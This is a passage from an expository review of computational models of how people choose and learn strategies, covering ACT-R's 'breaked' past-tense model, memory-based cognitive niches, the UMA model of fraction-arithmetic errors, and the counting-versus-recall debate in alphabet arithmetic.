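The compiled rule is faster but works only for the word "vanilla". ACT-R cannot merge two rules if the second depends on visual information that the first requests, because the merged rule would respond to a word before the visual module had encoded it.

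A new rule has no record of success, a problem that Siegler solved with novelty points. In ACT-R, a compiled rule starts with an expected success of 0, so the model will not choose it at first. Each time the same two rules act in succession, the model creates the compiled rule again and closes 5% of the remaining gap between its expected success and that of the first rule. The gap halves after about 14 repetitions and shrinks to a tenth after 45. The new rule usually succeeds as often as the old ones and takes less time, so it eventually replaces them.

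### How a model learned to say "breaked"

The best evidence that compilation can add a useful strategy comes from language. Young children learning English often say "broke" correctly at first, later sometimes say "breaked", and eventually return to "broke". *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?* (Taatgen and Anderson, 2002) explains this with a model that starts with three strategies. It can recall a past tense it has heard, form one by analogy with another verb, or leave the verb unchanged.

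The analogy strategy uses two rules. One recalls an example, such as "walk" and "walked", and copies its ending. The other applies when the rest of the example matches the original verb, and copies the new verb unchanged. When the two act in succession on a regular example, compilation combines them into a new rule that forms the past tense of any verb by adding "-ed". This rule is far more general than the one for "vanilla" because the ending built into it suits most verbs.

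Taatgen and Anderson simulated a vocabulary of 478 verbs, with each verb appearing about as often as it does in English. For every past tense the model produced, it received two correct ones as input. Nobody corrected its mistakes, so it could compare strategies only by the effort they took. It learned the "-ed" rule in the second simulated month, and by about the fourth month it preferred that rule to leaving verbs unchanged. From then on, when it could not recall "broke", it usually produced "breaked".

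The model still preferred recall, because Taatgen and Anderson assumed that adding an ending requires extra work to make the word pronounceable. As the model heard "broke" more often, its memory of the word became more reliable and "breaked" gradually disappeared. Its overall accuracy on irregular verbs hardly fell. Before learning the rule, it had been saying "break" instead of "broke", a mistake that listeners rarely notice in a child, and the rule replaced these errors with more obvious ones like "breaked".

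Adam and Sarah, two of the children whose speech Taatgen and Anderson compared with the model's, also began to make errors like "breaked" when they started adding "-ed" to regular verbs more consistently. Children make fewer such errors on verbs that their parents use often, with a correlation of −0.34, and the model's correlation was stronger, at −0.59. The timing matches less well, because Adam's and Sarah's errors increased more gradually than the model's and did not decline during the study. Taatgen and Anderson suggest that children avoid verbs they don't know well, whereas the model had to attempt all of them.

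When Taatgen and Anderson reduced regular verbs to less than 10% of the vocabulary and less than 5% of the words used, the model still learned the rule, only slightly later. An earlier neural network by Plunkett and Marchman hardly generalised when regular verbs made up less than half its vocabulary. In ACT-R a few regular examples are enough, because the rule always produces an answer and the model quickly learns that it is useful.

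In another simulation, Taatgen and Anderson gave the model no examples of past tenses, so it had to generate its own. They added a rule that could either change a verb or attach a random ending, and they penalized longer words. The model came to use mostly irregular forms for common verbs and regular forms for rare ones, as English does, for the same reason that Lebiere's program recalled common sums and counted out rare ones.

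The model learned the "-ed" rule from examples, but the modellers supplied part of it. They stored each past tense as a stem and an ending, and wrote analogy rules that compare those parts. The model therefore could not learn a pattern such as "ring" and "rang", where the vowel changes. *Constraints on Generalization* (Taatgen and Dijkstra, 2003) extended the model to use irregular verbs as examples, so it can produce mistakes such as "brang" as the past tense of "bring".

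Compilation also produces a narrower range of changes than SCADS does when it edits procedures. Taatgen and Anderson describe compilation as reasonably safe because it never produces a rule completely unlike those the model already has. It therefore needs no filter against absurd strategies. But a compiled rule preserves the effect of the two steps it combines, even if one of them is unnecessary, so compilation could make count-all faster but would not by itself turn it into min.

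### Strategies that memory rules out

A preference for a strategy is of little use to someone who lacks the facts the strategy requires. *Cognitive niches* (2011), by Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler, bases a theory of strategy selection on this limit. A strategy's cognitive niche is the set of situations in which a person can apply it, which depends on what that person has encountered and can still remember.

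Consider someone who has to say which of two cities is larger without looking anything up. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata (2008), in *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits*, describe two strategies that need very little knowledge. The recognition heuristic chooses a city the person recognises over one they don't. The fluency heuristic applies when the person recognises both, and chooses the one they recognise faster. Another strategy, take-the-best, compares the cities on facts such as whether they have a university, starting with the most informative, and stops at the first fact that favours one of them. Memory determines which of these strategies is available:

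| What the person can retrieve | Usable strategies |
|---|---|
| Neither city | Guessing |
| One city | Recognition heuristic |
| Both cities, but no further facts | Fluency heuristic, if one comes to mind noticeably faster |
| Both cities and a fact that separates them | Take-the-best, and possibly the fluency heuristic |

If a person recognises each of two cities independently with probability *r*, they will recognise exactly one with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). This is 18% if *r* is 0.1 or 0.9, and 50% if it is 0.5. The recognition heuristic can therefore be used most often when memory is neither very poor nor very good. Gaissmaier and colleagues describe a related ACT-R simulation by Schooler and Ralph Hertwig, in which the heuristic was most accurate at an intermediate rate of forgetting.

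Link, Marewski and Schooler (2016), in *An Ecological Model of Memory and Inferences*, tested whether ACT-R's activation equations could predict what people know about cities. They counted how often Wikipedia mentioned a city together with an attribute such as an airport, and used the counts to estimate how active each fact would be in memory. After setting the model's parameters with data from 128 people, they predicted the answers of 73 others. The predicted probability of retrieving a fact correlated 0.72 with the share of people who said they had heard of it, but the correlation for response times was only 0.34. The model is therefore better at predicting which strategies a person can use than how long each will take.

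Memory can limit which strategies are available without determining which one a person uses. According to Gaissmaier and colleagues, Marewski and Schooler found that people used the fluency heuristic most when they could retrieve no other knowledge about the cities. When people did have such knowledge, they preferred to use it, even though the fluency heuristic could still have given an answer. Link and colleagues propose that the choice among the strategies memory leaves available depends on speed, effort and accuracy. Marewski (2010) proposed the stronger hypothesis that the niches do not overlap, but also ran separate experiments on accuracy, effort and time. *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies* concludes only that memory might restrict the selection.

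Reder found that a problem that looks familiar can prompt people to try to retrieve the answer. They can therefore choose retrieval when their memory cannot supply the answer, and discover this only when retrieval fails.

### Strategies the modeller still supplies

*SSL* (Rieskamp and Otto, 2006) models how people learn to select among strategies they already have. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) applies the model to an experiment in which people predicted which of two companies' shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for a right answer but paid 1 penny for each piece of information. The model has two strategies, take-the-best and one that weighs all the evidence. It chooses each with a probability proportional to its expectancy, and adds every payoff to the expectancy of the strategy that earned it. On average, the fitted expectancies started at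 about 52 for take-the-best and 74 for weighing the evidence. Ten right answers from take-the-best, ignoring the price of information, would add 70 to its expectancy and raise its share from 41% to 62%. ACT-R estimates how good a strategy is per use, whereas this model accumulates a total, so a strategy also gains from being used often. Rieskamp found that people's preferences changed with experience, even though the cost of information should have made a strategy that uses little of it attractive from the start. But both strategies were in the model before it learned anything, and Rieskamp notes that researchers can only infer from people's behaviour that they are using them.

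Most of the ACT-R models have the same limitation:

| Model | Strategies supplied | Derived by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Building sticks | Undershoot and overshoot | How often a solver starts with each |
| English past tense | Recall, analogy and leaving the verb unchanged | The "-ed" rule and the changing use of all four strategies |
| Cognitive niches | Recognition, fluency and strategies that use further facts | Which strategies are usable for a given pair of cities |

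Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that writing rules in advance gives the modeller extra freedom to fit the data. This hardly matters for a choice between two buttons, because the necessary rules are obvious. The building sticks task gives the modeller more choice about which rules to write. In the tutorial version that *Utility Learning* describes, the modeller writes four rules: two that choose a strategy when one starting stick is clearly closer to the target, and two that can choose undershoot or overshoot regardless.

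Anderson and colleagues tried to reduce this freedom by giving a model the instructions for a task instead of the rules for doing it. Sixteen people learned from written instructions to identify aircraft on a simulated radar screen. Anderson and colleagues summarised these instructions in 13 rules and simplified the wording for the model. A general set of production rules interpreted the instructions one at a time, and compilation gradually turned them into rules for performing the task directly. The modellers no longer had to write a production rule for each step, but the instructions still specified the procedure.

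## One mechanism for correct and faulty procedures: the Unified Model of Arithmetic

In the arithmetic models described so far, most errors come from miscounting or recalling the wrong fact. In fraction arithmetic, children more often err by correctly carrying out a procedure that does not suit the problem. A child who answers 3/5 + 1/4 with 4/9 has added the numerators and denominators separately. Operating on them separately is correct for multiplying fractions but not for adding them.

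Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler (2017), in *A computational model of fraction arithmetic*, simulated such errors with a program called FARRA ("Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations"). Braithwaite and Siegler (2024), in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, extended it to whole numbers and decimals and called the new program UMA. Each program uses a single rule to choose among correct and faulty procedures, and learns about both from the same feedback.

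Faulty procedures belong in a child's repertoire because children switch between them and correct procedures. Siegler, Im and colleagues report in *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters* that most sixth and eighth graders in one study used different strategies on nearly identical fraction problems. They were hardly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The difficulty has also persisted. Asked whether 12/13 + 7/8 is closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21, only 24% of US eighth graders correctly chose 2 in 1978, and 27% did in 2014.

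### Correct rules and their faulty copies

UMA consists of production rules, like an ACT-R model, but it has its own equations for choosing among them and for learning. Braithwaite and Siegler wrote rules for the standard school procedures and then made faulty copies of some of them in two ways. In overgeneralisation, they deleted part of a rule's condition, so the program can use the rule on problems it does not suit. In omission, they deleted part of a rule's action, so the program skips a step.

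| Correct rule | Faulty copy | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| To multiply fractions, multiply the numerators and the denominators separately | For any operation, apply it to the numerators and the denominators separately | 3/5 + 1/4 = 4/9 |
| To add fractions with equal denominators, add the numerators and keep the denominator | For any operation, apply it to the numerators and keep the denominator | 4/5 × 3/5 = 12/5 |
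| To reach a common denominator, convert both parts of each fraction | Convert only the denominators | 3/5 + 1/4 = 3/20 + 1/20 = 4/20 |
| To divide, invert the second fraction and multiply | Multiply without inverting | 3/5 ÷ 1/4 = 3/20 |

The program links each rule to features of the problem: the operation, the kinds of number and, for fractions, whether the denominators are equal. Each link has a weight, which normally starts at zero. A rule's activation, *A*, is the average weight of its links to the features of the current problem. When several rules fit, the program chooses rule *j* with this probability:

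*P*(*j*) = e^(*gAⱼ*) / Σ e^(*gAₖ*)

The sum covers all the rules that fit. The parameter *g* sets how consistently the program favours rules with high activation. If *g* is 0, every rule that fits is equally likely to be chosen.

During training, the program receives feedback on its final answer to each problem. A right answer adds 1 to the links between the problem's features and the rules the program used. A wrong answer changes those links by 0.5 − *d*, where *d* is the learner's sensitivity to failure. If *d* is 0.9, a rule loses 0.4 each time it fails. If *d* is 0.1, it gains 0.4, so every use strengthens the rule, even when the answer is wrong. Unlike ASCM, UMA takes no account of how quickly a strategy works.

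UMA also stores answers to addition and multiplication problems with whole numbers from 1 to 10, and it uses a recall threshold like the 1984 program's. Its backup strategies are min for addition and repeated addition for multiplication.

### How 3/5 + 1/4 becomes 4/9

Given 3/5 + 1/4, UMA can reach 4/9 in these steps:

1. It registers three features: addition, two fractions and unequal denominators.
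2. It finds the rules that fit. The correct multiplication rule does not, because the problem is an addition. The correct addition rule fits, and so does the overgeneralised copy of the multiplication rule.
3. It chooses between them at random, weighted by activation.
4. If it chooses the faulty copy, it sets itself two smaller problems, 3 + 1 and 5 + 4, and solves each by recall or counting. It then states 4/9.
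5. In training, it learns that the answer is wrong and changes the faulty rule's links by 0.5 − *d*.

The faulty rule can be strong even if it has rarely worked for addition. Suppose practice has produced the following weights, which are invented, and ignore the other rules that fit:

| Feature | Correct addition rule | Faulty copy of the multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 40 | 5 |
| Two fractions | 60 | 55 |
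| Unequal denominators | 50 | 60 |
| Activation (average) | 50 | 40 |

The program chooses the faulty rule almost half the time when *g* is 0.01, 38% of the time when it is 0.05, and 27% of the time when it is 0.10.

Most of the faulty rule's activation comes from features that this addition shares with multiplication problems. On a multiplication problem, the faulty rule gives the same right answer as the rule it was copied from, so feedback strengthens whichever one the program used. Practising multiplication therefore strengthens a rule that causes mistakes in addition. UMA's training problems included 145 multiplications of fractions with unequal denominators and only 57 additions of such fractions.

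But children often make this error before anyone teaches them to multiply fractions, perhaps because they see a fraction as two separate whole numbers. To allow for this, Braithwaite and Siegler made the faulty rule available from the first fraction problem, although the program normally cannot use a procedure until a problem requires it. Multiplication therefore explains how the rule later gains strength, but not where children first get the idea.

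### A thousand simulated pupils

Braithwaite and Siegler trained UMA on 3,222 problems from *GO MATH!*, a US textbook series for grades 1 to 6, in textbook order. They left out word problems and long division. They ran 1,000 simulated pupils, one for each combination of ten values of *g*, five of *d*, four recall thresholds and five amounts of early counting experience. They tested each pupil after every grade, with learning switched off during the tests.

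They compared the sixth-grade results with those of 120 children who had solved 16 fraction problems and 92 who had solved 12 decimal problems, all in sixth or eighth grade.

| | Fractions | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, children | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| Correct answers, UMA | 52.6% | 73.8% |
| Children's errors that UMA also produced | 72.2% | 60.9% |
| UMA's errors that children also made | 77.5% | 82.2% |
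| Correlation between error frequencies | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The close match in overall accuracy on fractions is weak evidence, because Braithwaite and Siegler chose parameter values that had given reasonable results in early tests. The shares of errors in common are also a generous measure, since an answer counts as a match if a single simulated pupil gave it. The correlations are a stricter test because they depend on how often each error occurs. On 2/3 + 3/5, for example, 23% of the children and 26% of the simulated pupils answered 5/8. FARRA had reached a correlation of 0.88 with the same children's fraction errors, so UMA fit those errors almost as well while covering more of arithmetic with one set of parameter values.

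In whole-number addition, UMA's accuracy rose from 92.5% in first grade to 98.3% in sixth, mainly because recall replaced counting. In multiplication, 59% of its errors were correct answers to a neighbouring problem. For both UMA and children, the most common wrong answer to 6 × 9 was 45, the answer to 5 × 9.

On division, UMA was correct 41.6% of the time on 3/5 ÷ 1/5 and 16.3% of the time on 4/5 ÷ 3/5. Children were correct 35.8% and 20.0% of the time. UMA's difference in accuracy between the two problems would have been hard to plan. The faulty copy of the multiplication rule gives the right answer to the first problem, because 3 ÷ 1 is 3 and 5 ÷ 5 is 1. It works out less neatly on the second, because 4 ÷ 3 is not a whole number.

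### Why pupils make different mistakes

Braithwaite, Leib and colleagues (2019), in *Individual differences in fraction arithmetic learning*, had used FARRA to predict four patterns of strategy use, and UMA produced the same four:

| Pattern in fraction arithmetic | Children | UMA |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct strategies | 31% | 15% |
| The addition strategy on most problems | 25% | 12% |
| The multiplication strategy on most problems | 12% | 8% |
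| Several strategies for the same operation | 22% | 61% |
| None of these | 10% | 4% |

Simulated pupils with a low *g* tended to vary their strategies because they chose almost at random. Those with a high *g* and a high *d* tended to settle on correct strategies. Those with a high *g* and a low *d* were more likely to keep using one strategy for all problems, because failure did little to discourage its use.

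UMA produced far too many simulated pupils with varied strategies. Braithwaite and Siegler point out that they did not fit the parameters to these children, and that FARRA had come closer with other parameter values. They simulated exactly one pupil for each combination of values, and there is no reason to expect real children to be spread so evenly. The model therefore explains how the four patterns could arise, but not how common each should be.

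The simulated pupils may also be too consistent over time. Their accuracy in first-grade addition explained 28% of the variation in their sixth-grade fraction scores. In a study of children that Braithwaite and Siegler cite, third-grade addition explained only 9% of the variation in fraction arithmetic a year later. The grades and tests differ, but each simulated pupil kept the same parameter values for six years, which would strengthen the link between early and later scores.

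Later work estimates these differences from children's own answers. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Modeling students’ fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*, infer from a student's solutions which faulty rules the student favours. Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025), in *Parameterizing Individual Differences in Fraction and Decimal Arithmetic*, fitted a simpler model of strategy choice to 120 pupils in grades 5 to 9. Its parameters describe a pupil's overall preference for a strategy and the separate influences of relevant and irrelevant problem features. All of these varied substantially between pupils and related differently to the pupils' other abilities. The results support UMA's assumption that children differ in how they choose strategies, but they do not test its account of how those choices develop. Braithwaite's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists no publication with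 a newer version of UMA.

### Problems that textbooks leave out

Multiplying 3/5 by 1/5 takes the same steps as multiplying 3/5 by 1/4, yet children get the first kind of problem wrong more often. The procedure cannot explain this difference, but the textbooks can:

| Fraction problems | Number in UMA's training | Children correct | UMA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, equal denominators | 82 | 80% | 71% |
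| Addition and subtraction, unequal denominators | 130 | 55% | 55% |
| Multiplication, equal denominators | 6 | 37% | 55% |
| Multiplication, unequal denominators | 145 | 58% | 66% |

Of the 94 training problems with equal denominators, 87% were additions or subtractions, and 6 problems were divisions. The program therefore learns to associate equal denominators with the rule that keeps the denominator, and often uses that rule on 4/5 × 3/5. On this problem, 25% of the simulated pupils and 37% of the children answered 12/5.

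Decimals show a similar effect. Only one of the 66 decimal additions in the training problems combined a decimal with a whole number. Given 0.415 + 52, 24% of the simulated pupils and 28% of the children answered 0.467, which comes from lining up the last digits instead of the decimal points.

UMA's accuracy depends on more than how often a type of problem appears in training. It was less accurate on decimal multiplication than on decimal addition (65% against 83%), even though the training problems included nearly three times as many multiplications. Decimal multiplication has more steps that can go wrong, and children find it harder too.

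This explanation assumes that textbooks reflect what children practise. Siegler and colleagues describe a study in which 14 teachers supplied every problem they set during a school year. About 73% of the problems came from textbooks, and the rest were skewed in much the same way. Children also notice the skew. When asked to make up fraction problems, sixth and eighth graders usually chose equal denominators for addition and subtraction. How often they used particular fractions correlated at 0.78 with how often those fractions appeared in textbooks.

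The theory also passed a test outside the area it was designed for. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic*, used FARRA, which did not cover decimals, to predict how children would do decimal arithmetic. Earlier data had suggested that children do better on the types of decimal problem that are more common in textbooks, but some of the rarer types had also needed more calculation. When problems were matched for the amount of calculation, children still did better on the common types. Most of their errors came from using strategies that suit other problems, as FARRA implied.

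### Changing the mix of problems

If the skew causes some of the errors, a more balanced textbook should reduce them. Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler gave FARRA equal numbers of eight types of fraction problem, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 80%. But they also tripled the total number of problems and gave the simulated pupils better learning parameters, so the result does not show how much balance alone would help.

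UMA's equations imply a narrower prediction. With a balanced mix of problems, equal denominators would no longer favour the addition rule more than unequal ones do, so the gap between multiplication with equal denominators and multiplication with unequal ones should shrink. Other errors would remain, because the faulty rules would still give right answers on some problems and gain strength from them.

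The best experimental evidence that the mix of problems matters comes from teaching the equals sign, not fractions. Siegler and colleagues describe an experiment in which second graders used either a standard workbook or one with the same number of problems in more varied forms, such as \_\_ = 4 + 3. The pupils with the varied workbook understood the equals sign better, immediately and five to six months later. A similar experiment with fractions would test the model more directly.

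Siegler and colleagues expect balanced practice to work best alongside a better understanding of fractions. A child who knows that a sum must be larger than either of its parts can reject 4/9, because it is smaller than 3/5. SCADS applies such a check, the goal sketch, to new ways of adding whole numbers, but FARRA and UMA have no equivalent. Including the check in one program but not another could simply restate the fact that children make more absurd errors with fractions than with whole numbers. Siegler and colleagues attribute the difference to children's poor sense of how large fractions are. In one study, sixth and seventh graders placed the sums of fractions on a number line so inaccurately that they would have done better by always marking the middle.

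Children may also fail to use knowledge they have. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler found that many children showed an understanding of decimals when explaining solutions but not when calculating. A model of routine calculation can therefore reasonably leave out such knowledge, but it then cannot simulate what happens when a teacher prompts children to use it.

### Where the faulty rules come from

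Braithwaite and Siegler wrote by hand the faulty rule that leads to 4/9, so UMA does not invent that method. They argue that their freedom was limited because they could only delete parts of correct rules. Each faulty rule also applies to any number of problems and can combine with others in ways that are hard to foresee. The decimal part of the program has only four faulty rules, yet they produced the children's most common error on each of the 12 test problems.

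This constraint is useful, but researchers must still choose which parts to delete. UMA can omit converting the numerators when it finds a common denominator, but it has no rule that omits converting the denominators. Braithwaite and Siegler acknowledge that the theory does not determine which of the possible errors occur. They suggest that children avoid omissions that would defeat the purpose of a procedure, and they hope a later version will generate its own faulty rules. In the current version, knowledge of common errors could have guided the researchers' choice of deletions. Braithwaite and Siegler's *A Cognitive Model of Fraction Arithmetic* describes an early version of the fraction model that combined overgeneralisation with "repair" instead of omission. That version also accounted for most observed errors, so reproducing them is not enough to show that omission is the right mechanism.

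The program derives how often it uses each faulty rule, on which problems, and how this differs between pupils, but the modellers supplied the features it can learn about. If UMA did not encode whether denominators are equal, it could not learn to associate equal denominators with addition. Braithwaite and Siegler did not compare these features with alternatives, though problems that children made up suggest that children do notice whether denominators are equal.

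UMA thus uses a mechanism to explain how often errors occur, but still comes close to listing which errors are possible. Starting the model with every possible deletion would be a harder test, because practice and feedback would then have to eliminate the errors that children never make.

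## When two mechanisms produce the same repertoire: counting that speeds up or recall that takes over

In Siegler and Shrager's program, Lebiere's simulation and UMA, recall replaces counting as the learner practises. People do answer faster with practice, and the size of the numbers affects their speed less. But both changes would also occur if a child kept counting and got quicker at it. Université Grenoble Alpes' *MA+3* (2025), which outlines a project to adapt UMA to this problem, connects the question to teaching, since schools could promote either rapid counting or direct memorisation.

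Nobody has a record of all the sums a child has done, so researchers can only estimate how often the child has met each problem. Psychologists therefore teach adults alphabet arithmetic, where they know how often each person has met each problem. In C + 3 = F, for example, the answer is the letter three places after C. Adults know the alphabet but have no stored answers to such problems, so they start by counting "D, E, F". Usually they see a complete equation and judge whether it is true.

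### Two ways to become fast

Gordon Logan's instance theory, published in 1988, is the best-known account of how recall takes over. *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, by Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, explains the theory. Each time a person works out C + 3, memory gains another trace linking the problem with F. Recall and counting then run at the same time, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. With more traces, it is more likely that one produces the answer before counting does. If each trace independently has a 10% chance of doing so, recall comes first 10% of the time with one trace, 65% with ten and 99% with 44. Counting can therefore disappear from the repertoire without getting faster.

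Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the opposite view, that adults may still solve very small sums by counting, but so quickly and automatically that they do not notice. In their account, adults scan a short stretch of a mental number line or of the spoken number sequence. They think this works only for numbers from 1 to 4, because people can hold only about four items in a single focus of attention.

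Asking people how they solved each problem, as Siegler did with children, cannot distinguish fast counting from recall, because an adult who counts without noticing will report having remembered the answer. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* raises the same difficulty for brain-imaging studies that rely on such reports.

Researchers have therefore relied mostly on the slope, meaning how much longer people take for each extra unit they add. Groen and Parkman compared a slope of about 400 milliseconds in six-year-olds with one of 20 in adults. They thought 20 milliseconds was too short for a mental count, so they estimated that adults recall 95% of their answers and count for the other 5%, since 5% of 400 is 20. But an adult who counted every time, at 20 milliseconds a step, would have the same slope. If someone counts on a share *q* of problems and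 takes *c* milliseconds per count, the average slope is *q* × *c*, so a lower average could come from a fall in either one.

In their pure forms, though, the two accounts do have different consequences:

| Measurement after long practice | Recall has taken over | Counting has sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of time against the number added | Close to zero | Shallower than before, but above zero |
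| Largest number trained | About as fast as the others | Slowest |
| New problem on a practised stretch of the alphabet | Slow, because it has no traces | Fast, because its steps are familiar |

### The odd speed of the largest number

In 1991 Logan and Stuart Klapp trained eight people for 12 days to add 2, 3, 4 or 5 to ten letters of the alphabet. The slope, which is the extra response time for each increase of 1 in the number added, fell from 486 milliseconds to 45. Logan and Klapp considered 45 milliseconds too short to step from one letter to the next and concluded that the participants had switched to recall.

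That figure depends heavily on the +5 problems. Participants suddenly became much faster on these between the fourth and fifth sessions, and ended up faster on +5 than on +4. Thevenot and colleagues estimate from the published graph that the slope across +2, +3 and +4 alone was still about 125 milliseconds, which is roughly how long people take to recite each letter, silently or aloud. For example, if people took 1,000, 1,125 and 1,250 milliseconds on +2, +3 and +4, a time of about 1,110 milliseconds on +5 would reduce the overall slope from 125 to 45 milliseconds.

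Logan and Klapp attributed the sudden improvement to participants deliberately memorising the +5 problems, which would be a sensible strategy because those problems take the most counting. But in their second experiment, where +4 was the largest number, they had people memorise every problem, and people were still faster on +4 than on +3. Memorising only the largest problems cannot explain that result.

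Thevenot and colleagues suspected that the ends of the trained set also give people shortcuts. Someone who trains on the letters A to J sees P only in the false equation J + 5 = P, so they can reject the equation as soon as they see P. True equations at the end of the set may also be easier. O is the right answer only to J + 5, while G is the right answer to B + 5, C + 4, D + 3 and E + 2, so more memories compete when people see G.

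To test this, they trained 19 students for 25 sessions, with 300 presentations of each problem instead of Logan and Klapp's 144. Students still solved problems with the largest number unusually fast. End problems explained part of this effect, but some of it remained without those problems, and Thevenot and colleagues accept that people had memorised some of the largest problems. When they left out the largest number, the slope was still clearly above zero. Chouteau, Mazens and colleagues (2021) report this slope as 217 milliseconds in *A Computational Model of Counting along a Mental Line*, and as 235 milliseconds in a second experiment that extended training to a larger number.

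Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice speeds up counting and does not replace it with recall. Their results support only the weaker conclusion that people had not stopped counting. Someone who recalled 55% of the answers and counted out the rest at 486 milliseconds per step, the rate of Logan and Klapp's beginners, would have a slope of 219 milliseconds per step. The experiment therefore removes the best evidence for a complete switch to recall, but it doesn't show that counting got faster.

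Researchers had also looked for the switch from counting to recall in how people reject wrong answers. Someone counting four letters on from C reaches F before finishing, so they could reject C + 4 = F early, but they could not do this with C + 4 = H. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) found that differences in how long people take on these two kinds of equation do not establish a switch to recall either.

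### AutoCoP, a model that only counts

Chouteau and colleagues built a program called AutoCoP to find out how much counting could explain without any recall of answers. The program moves along a sequence one item at a time and records how often it has made each step. The time for a step is:

duration = 20 + 740 e^(−*n*/72) milliseconds

Here *n* is the number of times the program has made that step. A new step takes 760 milliseconds. After 72 repetitions it takes 292, after 216 it takes 57, and it never takes less than 20. Because the program gets faster at individual steps rather than whole problems, practice on one problem speeds up any other that uses the same steps. Working out B + 3 makes C + 2 faster, because both include the steps from C to D and from D to E.

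While it counts, AutoCoP must also keep the current letter, the number to add, the proposed answer and the running count in working memory. These fade with time, and the program pauses for 80 milliseconds to refresh any that become too weak. Slow counting therefore causes further delays, which disappear as the steps get faster.

Chouteau and colleagues replaced the alphabet with an invented sequence beginning X G R Q D F V K, so that even the order of the letters was new. Nineteen students learned it over a weekend and then judged 384 equations a day for 15 days, adding numbers from 2 to 5. Their average time fell from 5.2 seconds to 1.4. The slope fell from 760 milliseconds to 271 in the fifth session, 155 in the tenth and 82 in the last.

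Chouteau and colleagues interpret the later sessions as a plateau, where people still counted but had stopped improving. The evidence for this is weak, because the slope almost halved between the tenth and the last session, and with 19 people a change of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The slope might have kept falling in a longer experiment.

They took most of the program's settings from earlier research, such as 300 milliseconds for pressing a key, and fitted only the 740 and the 72 to their own data. The program reproduced the main pattern, in which times fall and the number added matters less and less:

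| Slope across +2, +3 and +4 | Students | AutoCoP |
|---|---|---|
| Session 10 | 233 ms | 255 ms |
| Session 15 | 111 ms | 152 ms |

However, the counting program was too slow on +5 and slightly too fast on the smaller numbers. By the fifth session the students were no longer significantly slower on +5 than on +4, a pattern that a program that can only count cannot produce. Chouteau and colleagues suggest that the students had begun to recall some answers to the largest problems.

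They also ran the program for 100 sessions, to imitate a sequence that people have known for years. The slope fell to 48 milliseconds, close to the 45 that Uittenhove and her co-authors had measured in adults. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the program's minimum of 20 milliseconds per step came from Groen and Parkman's data on adults, so with enough practice it was bound to reach a shallow slope above zero.

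### Letting counting and recall compete

*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026), by Chouteau, Mazens, Thevenot and Lemaire, describes the successor to AutoCoP. With practice, this program strengthens the link between a problem and its answer, and also gets faster at each step of counting. On each problem it uses the method with the shorter expected time. Unlike Siegler and Shrager's program, it may therefore count even when it could recall the answer.

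In a simplified version of such a rule, recall takes *r* milliseconds and each count takes *c*, so recall is quicker whenever the number to be added is greater than *r*/*c*. The counting times below come from AutoCoP's equation after 0, 72 and 144 repetitions of each step, but the recall times are invented.

| Stage of learning | One count | Recall | *r*/*c* | Problems counted | Problems recalled |
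|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 760 ms | 3,500 ms | 4.6 | +2, +3, +4 | +5 |
| Middle | 292 ms | 1,000 ms | 3.4 | +2, +3 | +4, +5 |
| Late | 120 ms | 500 ms | 4.2 | +2, +3, +4 | +5 |

Recall always starts with the largest number, where it saves the most time. After that, the repertoire depends on which method is improving faster, and problems can even switch back from recall to counting. We could not tell from the choices alone how fast either method is, because halving both times would leave every choice the same.

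The first test used data from adults who had spent three weeks learning alphabet arithmetic. They had memorised larger problems earlier than smaller ones, and the program did the same. The models of Siegler and Lebiere produce the opposite order, but they assume that small sums come up more often. Alphabet experiments usually present every problem equally often, so the time that recall saves can decide the order. The experiment therefore shows that slow counting can encourage recall, but it doesn't test whether this effect outweighs that of frequency in a classroom.

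The second test is more revealing because it used an experiment that varied what people practised. Some participants trained on neighbouring letters (A, B, C and so on) and others on every second letter (A, C, E and so on). Those who trained on the spaced letters relied more on recall, and the program also reproduced this result.

The spacing of the letters matters because neighbouring problems share steps. The earlier experiments used the numbers from 2 to 5. If a learner solves each problem with these numbers once, a step in the middle of the trained stretch comes up 14 times with neighbouring letters, but six or eight times with spaced ones. Spacing the letters therefore gives each step about half as much practice, even though each problem is practised equally often. Counting is then slower relative to recall, so *r*/*c* is smaller and recall becomes worthwhile for more of the problems.

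Neither of the pure accounts can easily explain this result. If counting never got faster, sharing steps would not affect it, and both groups would have the same number of traces for each problem. If people only counted, those with spaced letters would be slower, but they would not recall more. However, spaced letters could also make recall easier by reducing the number of competing memories. G is the answer to four problems with neighbouring letters, but to only two, C + 4 and E + 2, with A, C and E. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to change how many steps the problems share while keeping the overlap between their answers constant.

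Chouteau and her co-authors conclude that neither counting nor recall dominates at the end of learning, and that the two coexist in proportions that depend on the size of the problems and on how they overlap. This is a considerable change from the 2020 paper, which Thevenot also co-wrote and which rejected a shift to recall. It also makes the mechanism harder to identify, because a model with two processes that both improve can match more patterns than a model with one. Experiments that affect only one of the processes therefore become more important.

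### Do adults still count?

Results from three weeks of training cannot establish how adults solve 4 + 3 after decades of practice. The argument that they count quickly rests largely on response times. Uittenhove and her co-authors found that when adults added 1 to another number, their response times rose by 28 milliseconds per unit for numbers up to 4, but by only 7 milliseconds per unit for larger numbers. Thevenot and Barrouillet would expect a change at 4 if counting has to fit into a single focus of attention.

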